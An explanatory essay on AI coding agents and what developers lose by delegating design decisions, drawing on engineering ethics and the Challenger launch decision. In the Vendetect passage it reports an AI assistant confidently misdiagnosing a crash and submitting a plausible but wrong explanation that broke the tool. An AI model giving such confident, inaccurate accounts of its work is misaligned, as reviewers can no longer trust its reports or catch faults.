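# Directing AI coding agents: management, engineering judgement and what is lost when technical decisions are delegated

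## Coding agents and the decisions inside a programming task

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given a programming task in ordinary language, it reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Developers took up these tools quickly in 2025, and by late 2026 agents were drafting a large share of the code professionals work with.

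A developer who uses a coding agent delegates both a task and the choices needed to complete it. A task that takes one sentence to state can leave dozens of decisions open, and a few of them may shape the software for years. Some critics hold that a developer who leaves those decisions to an agent has stopped doing engineering and become a manager of work they have not seen. Others reply that the developer still exercises judgement in a different form, or that the agent's judgement is good enough to rely on. Which view is right depends largely on which decisions the developer actually delegates.

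Agents work within the routine that software teams already used to check one another's code. An automated test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks whether the result matches what the test's author expected. A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into the team's shared code, with every added and deleted line marked. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. Technical debt is the extra work a team takes on when it accepts code that runs today but will be harder to change later.

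### From request to finished change

Earlier AI programming tools mostly completed code or answered questions. With code completion, the developer types the beginning of a line or function, the model suggests a continuation, and the developer accepts it or keeps typing. Each suggestion is short and appears where it would be inserted. With an agent, the developer describes an outcome and doesn't look at the code again until the agent has taken many steps.

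Commercial agents are large programs, and some of their makers keep the code private. To show how a coding agent works, Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a deliberately small one named Ark, which has 1,471 lines of code. Its core is an 18-line loop. On each pass, Ark sends the language model a bundle of text, and the model replies with a line of reasoning and one action. Ark performs the action on a copy of the project, records the output, and includes it in the next bundle. The model can choose from five actions: listing files, reading a file, searching text, running the tests, and ending the task. Codex has more than 20 such tools, but Valente found that it uses the same loop, with the model choosing each action.

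The model retains nothing between calls, so each time the program must send all the information the model has to work from. Ark sends standing instructions on how to behave, the developer's request, a summary of the files read and searches made so far, and the four most recent steps in full. If the project has a file named AGENTS.md, where a team writes down its conventions and commands for agents, Ark includes that too. The text doesn't include reasons that exist only in a colleague's memory.

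The loop ends when the model signals that it is finished and supplies its proposed edits, or when it reaches the limit on passes. Ark then shows the edits to the developer and waits for approval before applying them. The model therefore decides whether the work is ready to hand over, based on whatever evidence it has collected.

That evidence can be thin. Valente gave Ark ten small maintenance tasks on a toy shopping application. Ark solved eight, averaging about seven actions and 23 seconds per task. In one failure, it renamed a function and updated the test it could see, but missed another part of the program that still used the old name. In the other, it only partly repaired some faulty input checks. Both times the visible tests passed, and only hidden tests, run afterwards, exposed the fault. Ark used a small, cheap model and tried each task once, so its failure rate is weak evidence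 about the leading agents of late 2026. But a more capable agent also stops when it judges that it has enough evidence, and a passing test is evidence only about what that test checks.

### An example: the order email

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to add a feature that emails customers when their order ships. The agent searches the code for where an order's status changes to "shipped". It reads that file and nearby files, finds that the shop sends mail through an outside provider, writes the new code, runs the tests and opens a pull request.

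Along the way, the agent has had to decide several things that the request left open, including how to send the email. The code that marks the order as shipped can make a direct call, contacting the mail provider immediately and waiting for an answer. Or it can put the job on a queue, a stored list that a separate process works through in its own time.

The provider will sometimes be down, and the software must then drop the email, try again (how many times, and for how long?) or alert a person. Trying again can create duplicates. The provider may accept an email and send back a confirmation that gets lost, in which case a second attempt sends the customer a second copy. Preventing this requires a record of which emails have already gone out, and that record has to be stored somewhere.

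The agent could stop and ask the developer about any of these decisions, or it could make them itself and carry on. If the developer tries the feature once under normal conditions, one order ships and one email arrives whatever the agent chose.

### Typing, local design and architecture

A developer can hand over three separate things in a task like this one: typing the code, choosing the local design, and choosing the architecture.

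Typing is producing the text of a solution that somebody has already worked out. A developer who tells the agent to use the shop's existing queue, retry five times, and store the order number of each email sent has delegated little besides the typing. Some experienced programmers work this way on whole projects. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about working with agents, quotes Graham Dumpleton on wrapture, a new testing library. An AI assistant wrote every line of it, but Dumpleton had long experience in the field and knew what the result needed to be. He called the AI "the means of producing it rather than the source of the design". Similarly, Codex wrote almost all of Ark, but Valente reviewed all of that code, and 55 of the project's 150 saved changes reorganised the code to make it cleaner and easier to read.

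Local design covers choices whose effects stay within a small area of the code, such as how to split up a function, what to name it, or whether to reuse existing code. In the order example, the agent might add the new message to the shop's existing set of email templates or write a separate one. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, a March 2025 memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, lists such choices that an agent got wrong. It built a user interface component that the project already had. While tidying other code, it passed a value into a component that could already get that value itself. Neither mistake necessarily stops a program from working, and a developer who notices one can fix it in minutes, but if left alone they build up as technical debt. Agents have improved a great deal since the memo was written, so its list is more useful as an illustration of local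 design than as a guide to how often agents now get it wrong.

An architectural decision is a choice about a system's structure that is hard to reverse, such as how to divide the system into parts or where to keep its data. The shop's choice between a direct call and a queue can become an architectural decision. Once receipts, refund notices and stock alerts all go through the queue, somebody has to keep it running, and removing it means changing every feature that uses it.

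A developer can't reliably tell which of these they are looking at from the size of an edit. If the shop's software framework includes a queue, an agent can start using it in a few lines, while a purely local cleanup may change hundreds.

Agents can also change how hard a technical decision is to reverse. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Willison recounts that the work took 11 days and added more than a million lines. Sumner says that until very recently, a project like Bun could not reverse its choice of language. Bun had a large advantage because its tests were written in a third language and could check the new version's behaviour against the old. Where such tests exist, agents may make some architectural decisions as easy to reverse as ordinary ones. They help less with consequences outside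 the code, such as a duplicate email that a customer has already read, because rewriting the code cannot undo them.

The largest body of evidence on how many of these decisions developers hand over is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and credit each one to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, which the researchers summarise as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

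That gloss is a little too simple, because the split between planning and execution doesn't match the split between architecture and everything else. The choice of programming language is often architectural, yet it counts as execution. The choice between a direct call and a queue could count as either, depending on whether the model sorting the decisions classified it as an approach or as a detail of the code. So the 80% of execution decisions credited to Claude includes a lot of local design and probably some architecture, in proportions nobody has measured. Claude also made about 30% of the planning decisions. The study excludes sessions that ran without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of all use, and the agent presumably makes a larger share of the decisions in those sessions.

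### How much code agents write

Anthropic is the extreme case among companies that publish figures on AI-written code. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an Infobae article, reports on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Over the three months to the end of September, code contributed per engineer per day averaged more than 45 times its 2024 level. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human revision.

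Figures for the wider industry are lower but rising fast. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) summarises GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the latest annual count of activity on the site, where many programmers store and share their code. In March 2026, 17% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's draft. By September the share was above 40%, or 110 million pull requests in a month.

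These numbers measure how much of the code agents wrote, not who made the design decisions. Dumpleton's library would count as entirely machine-written, even though Dumpleton designed it. At a company where agents write 90% of the code, the engineers might make all of the structural decisions or none of them.

Anthropic's engineers, according to the prospectus, increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing code line by line. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, a typical session had only about four exchanges. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100, and about 2,400 words of output. People who delegated more of the decisions also stepped in less often. The agent took about eight actions between interventions when users kept most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

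Reading the agents' code is now the slow part. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described human code review as the bottleneck at the company by mid-2026. Willison cites Anthropic's count of merged changes, which rose from about 2,500 per day in May to more than 30,000 per day in September. One response has been to have an AI review changes before a person does. In a post that Willison quotes, Addy Osmani, Morgan Westlee Lunt and Qing Wang write that Claude has reviewed and fixed most of the Claude Code team's changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. Willison thinks the key skill is now to instruct an agent confidently and then verify confidently that it made the change correctly. He treats reading every line as only one way to verify.

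A few teams have gone much further. Jacob Sansbury runs Spawn, an online game whose players reshape its world by typing requests. Sansbury says agents change the live game directly and release new versions every hour. About 60% of the work begins with an error in the running game, a bug report, something odd in the logs or a feature request, and many of the bug reports come from the game's AI character. An agent then decides whether a reported bug is worth fixing, so agents now choose some of the tasks as well as designing and writing the code. Willison thought this was working surprisingly well for a game, but had trouble imagining it for software where a failure would be more serious.

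## Engineering judgement and management judgement

People who call a developer using a coding agent a manager assume that managing and engineering take different kinds of judgement. They do, but one person can exercise both, sometimes in the same meeting. Writers on engineering ethics have long argued about the boundary between them.

Engineering judgement is the trained ability to decide a technical question well when no rule settles it, and to give technical reasons for the decision. Management judgement is the ability to decide well about goals, priorities, resources, and whom to trust with which work. At the online shop in the earlier example, choosing between a queue and a direct call to the mail provider takes engineering judgement. Deciding whether shipping emails are worth a week of work, and who should do it, takes management judgement.

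### Deciding where no rule settles the question

In *A Plea for Judgment*, the philosopher Michael Davis (2011) describes judgement as a disposition to act as competent members of a discipline do. Someone could know everything engineers know and still lack it. Davis compares such a person to a reference book, which is useful to consult but can't do the engineering.

On this account, judgement needs reasons that pull in different directions. Someone betting on a fair coin can decide on heads but can't judge that heads is better, because there is no reason to prefer it. Arithmetic leaves no room for judgement either, because anyone who follows the procedure correctly gets the same answer. The shop's queue does require judgement. It protects the emails when the provider is down, but it also gives the team another piece of software to keep running, and no formula determines how to weigh one against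 the other.

Davis rejects the common practice of calling such a decision a "judgement call", meaning that any of the options would do. Two structural engineers may recommend different designs for the same skyscraper without either making a mistake, but each has to give reasons, and other engineers can assess whether those reasons are relevant and how much weight they deserve. Davis also distinguishes judgement from decisiveness. A programmer can make a computer decisive by telling it to pick the second option on the list whenever its other criteria fail.

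Students can get engineering knowledge from books and lectures, but Davis thinks they acquire judgement mainly by solving problems under the supervision of people who already have it. Judgement also depends on knowing the particular case. We trust an engineer's view of a bridge more if she has walked across it and crawled among its girders. In software, the equivalent is probably having read the code and been on call when it broke. An outsider who can't follow the technical reasons has to rely on the engineer's training and record.

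Engineering judgement can fail because the engineer's knowledge is out of date or too general for the particular problem. It can also fail when an engineer treats past successes as evidence about untested conditions. This reasoning contributed to the Challenger disaster, discussed below.

Davis held that no computer program could have judgement as long as programs consist entirely of algorithms. In this view, chess programs that beat people substitute for judgement without exercising it. The definition used here concerns the quality of decisions and the reasons for them, so it leaves open whether a coding agent can have engineering judgement.

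### Which decisions belong to managers

The widely used textbook *Engineering Ethics* (Harris, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) describes managers as custodians of an organisation. They measure its well-being mostly in money, but also consider its public image and its employees' morale. Managers usually weigh all these considerations against one another. Engineers are more inclined to rank considerations, so that a design must meet minimum standards of safety and quality before cost or marketability counts.

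The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a cheaper mail provider loses one message in a hundred. A manager might weigh the lost messages against the saving and accept them. An engineer would first ask whether the shop can tolerate that loss, and if the messages were password resets, might reject the provider regardless of price.

People learn management judgement largely by running things and living with the results, such as a budget that ran out or a promise to a customer that the team couldn't keep. A manager shows poor judgement by backing the wrong goal or trusting the wrong person. Managers can also trade away a minimum technical requirement because nobody told them it was a minimum, or because they were told and didn't recognise it as one.

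Harris and colleagues offer criteria for sorting decisions between the two groups. A proper engineering decision is one that engineers should make or that engineering standards should govern. It involves technical matters that require engineering expertise, or it falls under the ethical standards in engineers' professional codes, above all the duty to protect public health and safety. A proper management decision must both involve the organisation's well-being, through factors such as cost, scheduling, marketing or morale, and not force engineers or other professionals into unacceptable compromises with their own technical or ethical standards.

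That last condition gives engineering standards priority when the two conflict substantially. If engineers want far more safety or quality than is acceptable, however, the textbook leaves open whether their view should prevail. It also deliberately leaves "technical matters" and "unacceptable" undefined, because its authors doubt that a definition would settle the disputed cases. They compare those cases with clear ones instead.

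Harris and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an engineer choosing a valve for a chemical plant. The choice is an engineering decision if valve B fails the minimum specification and has contributed to fatal accidents, while valve A is excellent and costs 5% more, which the firm can easily afford. Managers should decide if the valves are equally good and safe, but B is 15% cheaper and arrives sooner, and each supplier is a potential customer of the firm. They think reasonable people could disagree about who should choose if A is slightly more reliable over the long term, and therefore somewhat safer, while B is 10% cheaper and available sooner. They warn against just counting the factors on each side, because one serious safety problem can outweigh several commercial advantages.

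### The Challenger teleconference

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard. The contractor Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, the pressure of the burning fuel was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The second ring was a backup.

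On the afternoon of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for launch time the next morning was unusually cold, about 26°F (−3°C). That evening they discussed it by telephone with NASA officials at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the booster programme. The main record of the call is the testimony participants later gave, under public scrutiny, to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission.

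Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would make the first ring seal more slowly. Cold rubber is harder, and he compared the difference to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". The grease around the ring would also thicken. A delay of a fraction of a second mattered because the joint flexed open as the pressure rose. Bench tests showed that the rings could keep contact with the metal for about the first 170 milliseconds. If the first ring sealed later than that, the engineers could no longer count on the backup ring.

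The best evidence came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left the grease behind it jet black. But gas had also got past a ring on an October 1985 flight launched at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly had inspected the parts from both flights and said the colder one showed much more gas leakage. NASA officials asked for numbers, which Boisjoly didn't have, although he and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how cold rubber springs back. Allan McDonald, who directed the booster motor project at Thiokol, later conceded to the Presidential Commission that much of the temperature data was inconclusive, though some of it pointed in the wrong direction.

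Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy, deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, argued that the data didn't overturn the existing case for flying. NASA had no temperature limit for the joint, the shuttle had flown 24 times without one, and Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch.

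Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the blackened grease. According to Boisjoly, Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other vice-presidents agreed to recommend launching. A booster joint failed to seal, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing everyone aboard.

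The four men agreed on technical grounds. They concluded that the first ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that if it failed, the second ring was in position. Mulloy also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F (−1°C). When questioned later, he acknowledged that those tests had used a special device, not an actual joint.

Harris and colleagues find two reasons in Mason's testimony for calling the launch a management decision. The first was that the engineers weren't unanimous. They are sceptical of this, because Boisjoly recalled Mason asking that night whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. The second was that nobody could calculate how long the cold ring would take to move, so the choice required "a judgment rather than a precise engineering calculation".

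Mason's second reason depends on treating engineering as calculation and leaving everything else to management. If Davis is right, that is backwards, because engineers need judgement most when calculation can't settle a question. The mistake would be even more damaging in software, where few design choices can be calculated. By Mason's rule, the choice between a queue and a direct call would belong to management because nobody can compute the answer.

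Harris and colleagues conclude that the decision to launch was properly an engineering one, although not a textbook example. They see no evidence that a delay would have endangered Thiokol as a company. The forecast was more than 20°F below the temperature of any earlier launch, while engineers normally change conditions in small steps. The data were limited but suggested danger. Lives were at stake, including those of astronauts who didn't know about the O-ring problem and so couldn't consent to the risk.

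It is less clear what changed when Lund went from thinking as an engineer to thinking as a manager. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, find it implausible that Mason was asking him to put his technical knowledge aside and concentrate on his boss, staff and customer, since Mason was an engineer too and had just gone back over the evidence himself. That reading would follow from the idea that managers handle people and engineers handle things.

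Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had moved. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, Lund told the Presidential Commission, he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and couldn't. Such proof was never available. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on the day of the accident, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. The managers had the same evidence from the rings, tests and flights as before, but they now asked whether it was enough to stop the launch instead of whether it was enough to go ahead.

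### Did managers overrule the engineers?

The commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems internally. The senior officials who approved the launch never heard about Thiokol's objection. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of Challenger.

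The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes that story in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* uses her conclusions to re-examine the teleconference. Vaughan argues that the managers didn't knowingly gamble with lives or break NASA's rules. Over several years, engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol had found damage to the O-rings, analysed it and judged it acceptable, and each acceptance became the starting point for the next. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By the group's standards for technical arguments, the case against launching was weak because it had gaps and lacked numbers. Schedule pressure had mostly acted earlier, by shaping what everyone had come to regard as normal.

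Much of the commission's evidence supports Vaughan. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it did, the Presidential Commission reports, both organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. Boisjoly's main chart that night came unchanged from an earlier presentation, where it had set out the reasons for continuing to fly. Job title also did not determine who favoured a delay. Hardy, who was appalled by the advice to wait, held a senior engineering post. Robert Ebeling, who called Thiokol's engineers together to discuss the cold, was a manager. So was McDonald, who told Ebeling that this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision" and was still arguing for a delay late that night.

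Vaughan's account undermines the idea that engineering judgement was sound and management judgement spoiled it. People on both sides gave engineering reasons, and some of the bad judgement was engineering judgement that had gone wrong gradually, with general agreement. The last half hour is still a problem, because four executives took over a technical question and accepted a burden of proof that Lund later said he should have noticed was reversed.

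### An architect, a reviewer and a buyer

Many people in software companies have titles that reveal little about which kind of judgement they use. A chief architect, for example, may decide how a company's systems fit together without having written code in years. An architect who studies how the systems behave and can explain why two of them shouldn't share a database is still exercising engineering judgement, as Graham Dumpleton was when he designed a library that an AI assistant typed. One who last looked closely at the systems five years ago may still know the general principles, but has lost the detailed knowledge engineers get from working directly on the systems. That architect's decisions then depend on what other people report, and on knowing which of them to believe.

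A technical lead who reviews other people's designs may be exercising either kind of judgement. Davis notes that some judgement, such as a referee's verdict on a journal article, may involve only weighing the available alternatives, while much good judgement goes into creating alternatives. A lead who reads a proposal for the shop's queue, asks what happens when a confirmation gets lost, and sends the design back is exercising engineering judgement, even though the design is someone else's. A lead who approves it unread because its author has never let the team down is exercising management judgement, since the lead has judged the author and not the design. It may be good management judgement, and the design may be fine.

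Choosing a supplier on cost is an easy case for a manager when, as with the two valves, the options are equally good. NASA's 1973 choice of Thiokol to build the boosters was harder. The evaluation board ranked Thiokol last of the four bidders on design and development and first on management. The selection officials chose it mainly because it was substantially cheaper. They decided that the technical criticisms were "readily correctable" and that correcting them would cost less than the saving.

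Preferring the cheaper bid was a management decision, but it rested on a claim that only engineering judgement could support, about how easily engineers could correct a design. The officials also praised the joint with two O-rings as an innovation that made the booster more reliable. Thiokol changed the design of the seal afterwards, and Marshall's own engineers were objecting to the joint by 1977, so this choice does not by itself explain the accident. Still, a manager who compares prices has usually accepted somebody's technical opinion that the products are comparable, perhaps without noticing.

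Lund was both an engineer and an executive, so he had to exercise both kinds of judgement. Harris and colleagues think someone in that position should have made the launch decision as an engineer. A developer at a small company is often in the same position, deciding in one afternoon whether a feature is worth building and how to store its data. Even Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to hear an engineer's advice and then decide, though he objected to how they made this decision.

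### A test of engineering judgement

Job titles don't settle whether someone is exercising engineering or management judgement, so it is more useful to look at a particular decision. It helps to ask whether the person can give the technical reasons for the choice, name the alternatives they rejected, and say what would show the choice to be wrong.

A developer at the shop might answer that the emails go through a queue because the mail provider has an outage most months, and a direct call would freeze the warehouse screen while it waited. The developer considered a direct call with a short time limit, but that would lose emails during an outage. The queue would be the wrong choice if outages became so rare that it caused more trouble than it prevented. Another developer might say that the agent suggested a queue and the tests passed, which is a reason to accept the work but not a technical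 reason to have a queue.

Boisjoly passes the test. He explained how cold would slow the ring, addressed the warm flight that seemed to contradict him, and knew which measurements could settle the matter because he had spent months trying to get them. Mulloy nearly passes too. He gave technical reasons for flying and for rejecting the 53°F limit, and an experiment showing that a cold ring failed to seal would have counted against him. The test therefore identifies who is exercising engineering judgement, not who is right. Lund, after he changed his mind, has trouble with the third question. By his own account he was looking for proof that the motor wouldn't work, and no evidence available before the launch could have proved that.

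The test can be unfair to people who decide well but explain badly. Davis counts a skilled practitioner's recognition as judgement even when it involves no noticeable deliberation. An experienced programmer may sense that a design will cause trouble before being able to say why, and a long record of good decisions is better evidence of their judgement than a fluent answer. But a colleague who has to maintain the system will eventually need the reasons, so an engineer can't rely on instinct indefinitely.

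A developer can also give a fluent answer without having judged the design. A coding agent can supply reasons and rejected alternatives along with its code, and the developer can repeat them after a minute's reading. Repetition is harder when the facts change. Suppose the shop began sending a hundred times as many emails, or the provider began guaranteeing never to deliver a message twice. A developer who has judged the design can work out which parts to reconsider, while one who has only read the agent's explanation will probably have to ask the agent again.

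## The argument that the developer becomes a manager of unseen work

Suppose the developer at the online shop merges an agent's shipping-email feature because the tests pass. The shop now has a queue that the developer never decided to have. Enthusiasts and critics of coding agents can agree that this developer has become a kind of manager. The critics add that engineering has dropped out of the process. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

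1. The agent makes the architectural choice.
2. The developer accepts the result without examining the reasons for it.
3. Setting goals and accepting results in this way is managing.
4. Managing does not itself supply engineering judgement about the work.

Therefore the developer is a manager of unseen work, and nobody accountable has exercised engineering judgement on it.

Only the conclusion's claim about managing depends on premise 3. Its other claim, that nobody accountable has judged the queue, holds if the developer never looked at the reasons for it, whether we call the developer a manager, a customer or the user of a tool. Premise 4 is meant to rule out the reply that managing the agent well is engineering enough.

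The argument also assumes that no colleague examined the design during code review, and that the agent itself isn't accountable. Willison defends the second assumption in a July 2026 post. He thinks an agent should never be the "directly responsible individual", a term Apple coined for the person who ultimately answers for a project's success or failure, because only people can take accountability for their actions. The queue may still have been a good choice, since an agent can choose well even if nobody accountable has checked its decision.

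### Who accepts which premises

People who welcome the change say that ordinary engineers now work as managers always have, keeping several pieces of work moving at once, giving feedback clear enough to act on, and answering for results as well as code. Most people who write about it agree that they are managing, but say they examine the work before accepting it.

In *We Are All Managers Now*, Cairns describes becoming an engineering manager at the software company Intellum, going from spending nearly all working hours on development to about a tenth, and having to find satisfaction in the team's results. Cairns thinks every engineer who relies heavily on agents now needs to make the same shift, and admits to grieving slightly for the coding. But Cairns also calls engineers the "quality gate" that holds an agent's work to standards they have spent a career developing, a job they aren't doing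 if they approve designs without looking at the reasons.

*Your AI coding agents need a manager* (Osmani, 2026) describes a busier version of this role. Osmani runs four or five agents in the background on simpler work while taking part directly in another three to five sessions that involve architecture or subtle product questions. Osmani thinks the skills of a strong technical lead carry over, because a lead already knows how to write a brief that covers the outcome, constraints and checks, and how to catch bad work early. Osmani wants each pull request to explain why the agent took its approach, and says developers shouldn't delegate system architecture or security-critical design, except to explore options. Since this manager still makes the architectural decisions, premise 1 is false and the argument's conclusion doesn't apply.

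*How much of a manager are you?* is the essay closest to accepting the whole argument. It dates from the early days of "vibe coding", Andrej Karpathy's name for accepting a model's changes without reading them. Its author once managed engineers at the company Segment, and learned there that a manager should think about the "what" and leave the "how" to the engineers. Working with an AI coding tool felt the same, because the author specified requirements and the model filled in the details. But a footnote adds that leaders must still examine and criticise the "how", and the essay advises against handing system design to a model.

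Critics object that the party with the least context now makes the decisions. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives an example from the firm's own software. A developer ran the firm's plagiarism detector, Vendetect, and asked Claude for help when it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated recursive function, rewrote the function, and submitted a long pull request with a detailed explanation.

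The engineer who had written that function months earlier reviewed the change and at first found the explanation plausible. The crash had gone, but Vendetect no longer produced any output and the tests were failing. A Python program can crash when a function calls itself too many times, but with its possible inputs this one would only ever call itself a few times. The real cause of the crash was that the developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS treats as the same name by default.

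Claude had changed a local design, not an architecture, and models have improved a lot since 2025. But Claude explained the change clearly and confidently, and it took tests and a reviewer who knew the code to show that it was wrong. A team that had lost its last reviewer with that knowledge would have had only the failing tests, and might have asked the agent to fix them.

David Abram, in a passage that Willison quoted in March 2026, rejects premise 1. Models can suggest code, Abram writes, but "they don't choose. That part is still yours." This is reasonable as a claim about who ought to decide, but it is wrong as a description whenever the developer leaves a question open and the agent settles it, as agents routinely do. The developer who merged the queue could have chosen something else, but didn't make a choice because they didn't know there was one to make.

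### Is "manager" the right word?

Graham Lee, a programmer who has also managed people, argues in *Management is the wrong analogy for LLM augmentation* that the comparison is poor. Lee says a good manager cares about employees, teaches them, and helps them grow until they could take over the manager's job. A language model has no career and doesn't learn from working with you. A decent manager also wouldn't treat a person the way developers treat agents, rewording a request until the answer matches what they would have done, or writing rules files with "increasingly desperate punctuation".

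Lee therefore calls an agent a tool, something like a text editor with a chat interface or a build script that doesn't always give the same result. If it must be compared to working with people, Lee thinks an outsourcing agency is slightly closer, especially one in another place with a different culture. The client can't rely on shared habits or unspoken knowledge, so it writes down exactly what it wants and sets points for feedback. But the client still expects the agency to improve over time and to show initiative when it meets a problem nobody mentioned, and Lee doesn't expect either from a language model.

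Other developers accept the word "manager" for part of the job. A manager's technical work, such as dividing up a project and checking the results, carries over, but most of what a manager does for people has no equivalent. An engineer can start ten agents and discard them an hour later, and never has to hire them, settle a quarrel between them or find them a place in the organisation.

Lee is right about managing people, but premise 3 only needs management judgement about the work itself. A developer uses that judgement when they give one agent the email feature, keep the payment code for themselves and decide that neither is worth more than a day. Deciding whom to trust is the part of management that fits agents least well, because a manager comes to trust a colleague over years, while an agent's abilities can change when its provider releases a new model.

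Calling the developer a tool user or a client instead of a manager doesn't solve the problem. If the agent is a tool, the developer is like someone who signs off a calculation without knowing what the program calculated. The comparison with outsourcing makes the developer's position look worse, because an agency employs engineers who can exercise judgement on the client's behalf and later explain or repair a design. A developer who accepts an agent's queued work without looking at it has no such engineers to call.

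### The technical lead

A good technical lead looks like a counterexample to premise 4. The lead who sends back a colleague's queue design has delegated the work but is still doing engineering. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, argues that AI is pushing individual developers into this role, where they have to delegate as good engineering managers do and keep enough technical depth to make sound decisions.

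The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland describes a software maintainer who decides what to build and how it should behave, then checks whether the implementation matches, catching cases where the AI has confidently produced something that only looks right. The newsletter argues that senior engineers always had this skill, but that it has now become their main one. *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, published on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, likewise argues that experienced engineers matter more once others can build software, because they can judge whether to trust it.

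These people exercise both kinds of judgement, which is consistent with premise 4. The premise is only that managing doesn't supply the engineering judgement. The lead's engineering judgement plainly comes from years of building software and current knowledge of this system.

Current knowledge of the system may be the harder part to keep. Goedecke, in *You can't design software you don't work on*, argues that general principles rarely settle a design question in a large existing codebase. Useful discussions happen among a few engineers who work on the system every day, and hold little interest for anyone else. An engineer might explain, for example, that new behaviour can't go in one part of the system because that part lacks the information it needs, and supplying it would mean rewriting another part. Often the most valuable contribution is a small correction, such as pointing out that a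 colleague's recent change has made the information available. For this reason, Goedecke thinks architects who only draw up initial designs are doomed to fail.

Goedecke says that knowing a codebase well enough to judge it almost always means actively contributing to it. If that is right, the judgement of a technical lead who delegates all the coding will get worse over time. Nobody knows yet whether reading an agent's changes every day is a good enough substitute for contributing. New projects are easier, because there are no existing details to get wrong. Goedecke thinks general principles can guide the design of a new project, so an experienced developer should be able to judge an agent's proposal without having written any of the code.

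Goedecke's argument also favours human architects less than it first appears to, because an agent searches and reads the real files before it changes them, and an architect who last opened the code five years ago does not. But the agent lacks information that the files leave out, such as a promise to a customer that explains an odd-looking rule. So to add to the agent's judgement, a lead needs to know things about the system that nobody has written down.

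### Compilers and libraries

Programmers have long relied on decisions they rarely examine. A compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, decides where in the processor to hold each value and how to rearrange loops to run faster. A library, a package of ready-made code that other programs can use, contains many choices made by people the developer has never met. If using compilers and libraries is still engineering, using an agent may be too.

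Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, defends the comparison between language models and compilers. Compilers let programmers write in high-level languages instead of assembly, a much more detailed notation close to the processor's own instructions. Language models let them write in ordinary language, which Haldar sees as another large step in the same direction. The usual objection is that a compiler is deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), while a language model isn't. Haldar replies that all engineering involves combining unreliable and unpredictable components.

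Determinism is a distraction from the question of whether code can be trusted. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* imagines a compiler that picks storage locations at random, so that it produces a different file every time, but each file works equally well. The essay also describes making a small language model repeat its answers exactly, either by switching off the random element in its choice of words or by fixing the random numbers. Neither method made the model's code more trustworthy.

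Prompts lack the defined meanings that a compiler relies on. Java, for example, has an 892-page specification of how its programs must behave, and if a program behaves differently, the Java tools have a bug. Alperen Keles argues in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers* that many different programs can satisfy the same request in ordinary language, so the model has to fill the gaps.

The language's rules make the decisions a compiler hides safe to ignore, at least as far as the program's results are concerned. The shop's customers get the same email wherever the compiler stores a number. But some of the decisions an agent hides determine the results. A queue and a direct call both satisfy the developer's request, for example, but they behave differently when the mail provider goes down.

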